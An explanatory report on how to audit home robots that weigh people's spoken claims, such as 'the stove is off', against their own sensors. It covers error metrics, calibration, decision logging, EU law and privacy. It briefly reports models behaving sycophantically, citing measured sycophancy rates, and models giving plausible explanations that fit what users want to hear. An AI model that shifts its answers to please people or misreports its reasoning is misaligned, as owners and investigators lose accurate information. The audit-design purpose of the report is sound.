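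In 56% of the cases where ROAM wrongly reported that an object was missing, it had failed to reach the room. Uncertain recognition accounted for 31% and poor control of the search for 13%. A robot that never got into the kitchen should say so, rather than "I couldn't find the cup", which would needlessly make a truthful owner doubt their own memory.

### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published guidelines for their models' behavior that cover claims a model can't verify. OpenAI asks in its Model Spec that the factual content of an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the model not change its position just to agree. Anthropic notes in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model usually can't confirm who it is talking to. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that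 would work best across all of them.

OpenAI's rule keeps a robot from changing its reading under pressure, but it doesn't settle how much weight the robot should give a truthful witness. Anthropic's approach is closer to the reasoning about expected loss. If a thousand people said "the stove is off" from another room, some would be wrong, and the right policy depends on how many and on the harm that could result. Anthropic also wants Claude to scrutinize requests to loosen a restriction more than requests to be more careful, which matches the different standards for "go" and "stop". And it asks Claude to trust well-established tools unless there is clear evidence of a fault, which is a reasonable starting point for a thermal camera.

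Both companies wrote mainly for text-based assistants. Neither document gives a procedure for weighing a claim from a person at the stove against images from a camera across the room, so a robot's maker has to supply one and test whether the model follows it.

### A test set that varies one thing at a time

If the experts in a test set are always right and the children always wrong, nobody can tell whether the robot is responding to expertise, age or truth. An audit should therefore vary five things independently.

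| What varies | In the stove example | What should change in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The burner is really off, or really on | How often it turns out to be right |
| Speaker | At the stove or in another room; different ages and accents | Its belief, where the difference affects what the speaker can know |
| Wording | "It's off", "I think it's off", "I insist it's off" | Little, unless the words add information |
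| Stakes | The family is staying in, or leaving for the weekend | Its action, but not its belief |
| Sensor quality | Clean lens, smeared lens, covered lens | The weight it gives to its own reading |

The auditor should also run each scene with no claim. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* includes this baseline in its test, alongside a right claim and a wrong one. Without the baseline, the auditor can't tell whether a robot misread the stove or believed a false claim. The claims should be recordings of real voices, because typed claims bypass the microphone and the speech recogniser.

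Longer conversations need someone to play the speaker, and auditors often use another model. *FIGS* (2026) compared three such simulators, of increasing strength, on three assistants. Sycophancy rates barely changed, with Gemini 3.8 Flash's, for example, staying between 67% and 72%. But failures in the benchmark's other type of scenario rose steeply with a stronger simulator, so one simulated speaker may not be enough for an audit.

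### Measures

An audit should report at least five results:

1. False acceptance: the share of false claims that the robot acts on.
2. False rejection: the share of true claims that it dismisses.
3. Unresolved cases: the share of claims that it neither accepts nor rejects.
4. Calibration: whether claims that it rates as 90% likely are true about 90% of the time.
5. Gaps between groups of speakers on each of the other four.

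Overall accuracy can't replace these, because most of what people say about their own homes is true. The table shows three hypothetical robots that each hear 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. The penalty is 60 for acting on a false claim, 6 for dismissing a true one and 1 for leaving a claim unresolved.

| Robot | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Unresolved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
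| Accepts everything | 95.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3,000 |
| Weighs each claim | 89.5% | 10% | 4% | 6.2% | 590 |
| Never decides | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |

The first robot has the highest accuracy but does by far the most damage, because it has never rejected a claim. The third is useless even though it makes no false acceptances or rejections, so unresolved cases need their own column. A maker could also reduce both kinds of error by having the robot ask about everything, and only that column would show that they had done this.

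Auditors need to check calibration separately for cases where a claim conflicts with the sensors, because these are rare. Suppose a robot rates 1,000 claims as 90% likely. In 950 of them nothing conflicts with the claim, and 93% are true. In the other 50 the camera disagrees, and only 40% are true. Overall, about 90% of the claims are true, so the robot seems well calibrated even though it is far too confident in the conflicts, which are the cases that matter.

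An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can also measure how much weight it gives a claim. Yao and colleagues compare a model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one before and after the suggestion. They call the change the push. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the claim multiplied the odds, and that factor is in effect the likelihood ratio the model assigned to the speaker. Given the earlier percentages, the factor should be about 19.6 for someone at the stove and 4 for someone in another room. It would be 1 if the model gave people's claims no weight.

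Counting changed answers can't show this, because a model changes its answer only when it gives the claim enough weight to overcome its initial confidence. If a claim multiplies the odds of "off" by 19.6, a model that was 90% sure the stove was on will change its answer, while one that was 99% sure will put "off" at only 17% and keep its answer. Both models gave the claim the same weight, but a test that counts changed answers would classify the first as sycophantic and the second as robust.

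To distinguish a false acceptance rate of 5% for one group from 10% for another, an auditor needs more than 400 false claims from each. Serious hazards are even harder to audit, because 300 false claims without a single acceptance show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The auditor should also compare groups at the same distance and with the same view of the stove, and report transcription errors separately, so that the maker knows whether to repair the recogniser or the rule for weighing claims.

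### Reconstructing one decision

Test results don't explain why a particular robot left a particular burner on. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the relevant internal states. For a decision about a spoken claim, such a recorder would need to hold:

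1. the time, and the versions of the software and models in use;
2. the words as the recogniser heard them, with its confidence and any close alternatives;
3. who the robot thought was speaking, where they were and what they could see;
4. the sensor data, and the reading that the software derived from it before processing the claim;
5. the probability before the claim, the weight given to the claim and to the reading, and the probability afterwards;
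6. what the robot had already shown or told the speaker;
7. the actions it considered, the cost it assigned to each kind of mistake, and what it did;
8. any later check that showed who was right.

Suppose a family comes home on Sunday to a burner that has been on all weekend. The robot's log records even odds at the start, a factor of 9.5 toward "on" for the hot plate, a factor of 19.6 toward "off" for the claim, and a result of 67% for "off". An investigator can divide 19.6 by 9.5 to confirm that result. The log also records a threshold of 50%, which is meant for a family that is staying in. With the correct threshold of 91%, the robot would have gone to look, so the fault lies in how it judged the stakes. If the speaker had been in another room, the investigator would find a second fault, because the correct result would have been 30%.

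A language model's written explanation may be useful to the owner, but it can't replace these entries, because models can give a plausible account of a picture that fits what the user wanted to hear.

IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different audiences, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. One of the levels for users requires the system to answer a question such as "Why did you just do that?" A single log can supply both the one-sentence answer that the stove's owner needs and the calculations behind it that an investigator needs.

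### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. For machines that develop their behaviour through learning and work with some autonomy, it requires the software behind safety functions to record data on safety-related decisions. The maker must keep that data for a year, solely to show the authorities that the machine complies. Such machines must also stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Where relevant, they should communicate what they are about to do and why.

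The regulation exempts many household appliances, which fall under separate EU rules for electrical and radio equipment. It clearly covers a robot arm in a factory but may not cover a robot vacuum.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Such systems must also allow effective human oversight that accounts for people's tendency to rely too much on machines. These duties are not yet in effect, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, which would include most robots. Whether the duties apply to a given robot depends on the product law that covers it and on whether its AI performs a safety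 function.

Neither law mentions conflicts between spoken claims and sensor readings. A maker could comply with both laws by logging that a protective stop was released but not that someone had said "it's clear", even though an accident investigator would want the record of the spoken claim more.

### Recording speech at home

Recordings kept to check what someone said about the stove can also include an argument, a medical complaint or a child's secret. Visitors may not know that the robot is listening. Under the EU's data protection law, a company that collects such recordings must have a legal basis, collect no more than it needs and delete what it no longer needs. A duty to keep records of safety decisions doesn't justify keeping every conversation in the house.

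Most speech never affects a decision, so the robot doesn't have to store it. It could keep only the last 30 seconds of audio, in temporary memory on the device. If a claim changed what it did, the robot would save the few seconds containing the claim, along with the sensor reading and the calculation. The owner could see these entries and delete them, except while an accident was under investigation.

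Storing only the transcript would protect privacy better, but it would lose the evidence of speech recognition errors. If the recogniser turned "the stove isn't off" into "the stove is off", an auditor reading the transcript would blame the speaker for the robot's error. A reasonable compromise is to keep short, encrypted audio clips for a limited time when a claim concerns a serious hazard, and to store only the interpreted claim for everything else.

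Checking for gaps between groups requires knowing the speakers' ages, accents or disabilities. A robot that inferred these from its owners' voices would be building sensitive profiles of them, even if the aim was to treat them fairly. The maker can avoid this by testing with paid volunteers who agree to provide the information. These tests won't catch every problem in real homes, so residents also need a simple way to report that the robot keeps ignoring them.
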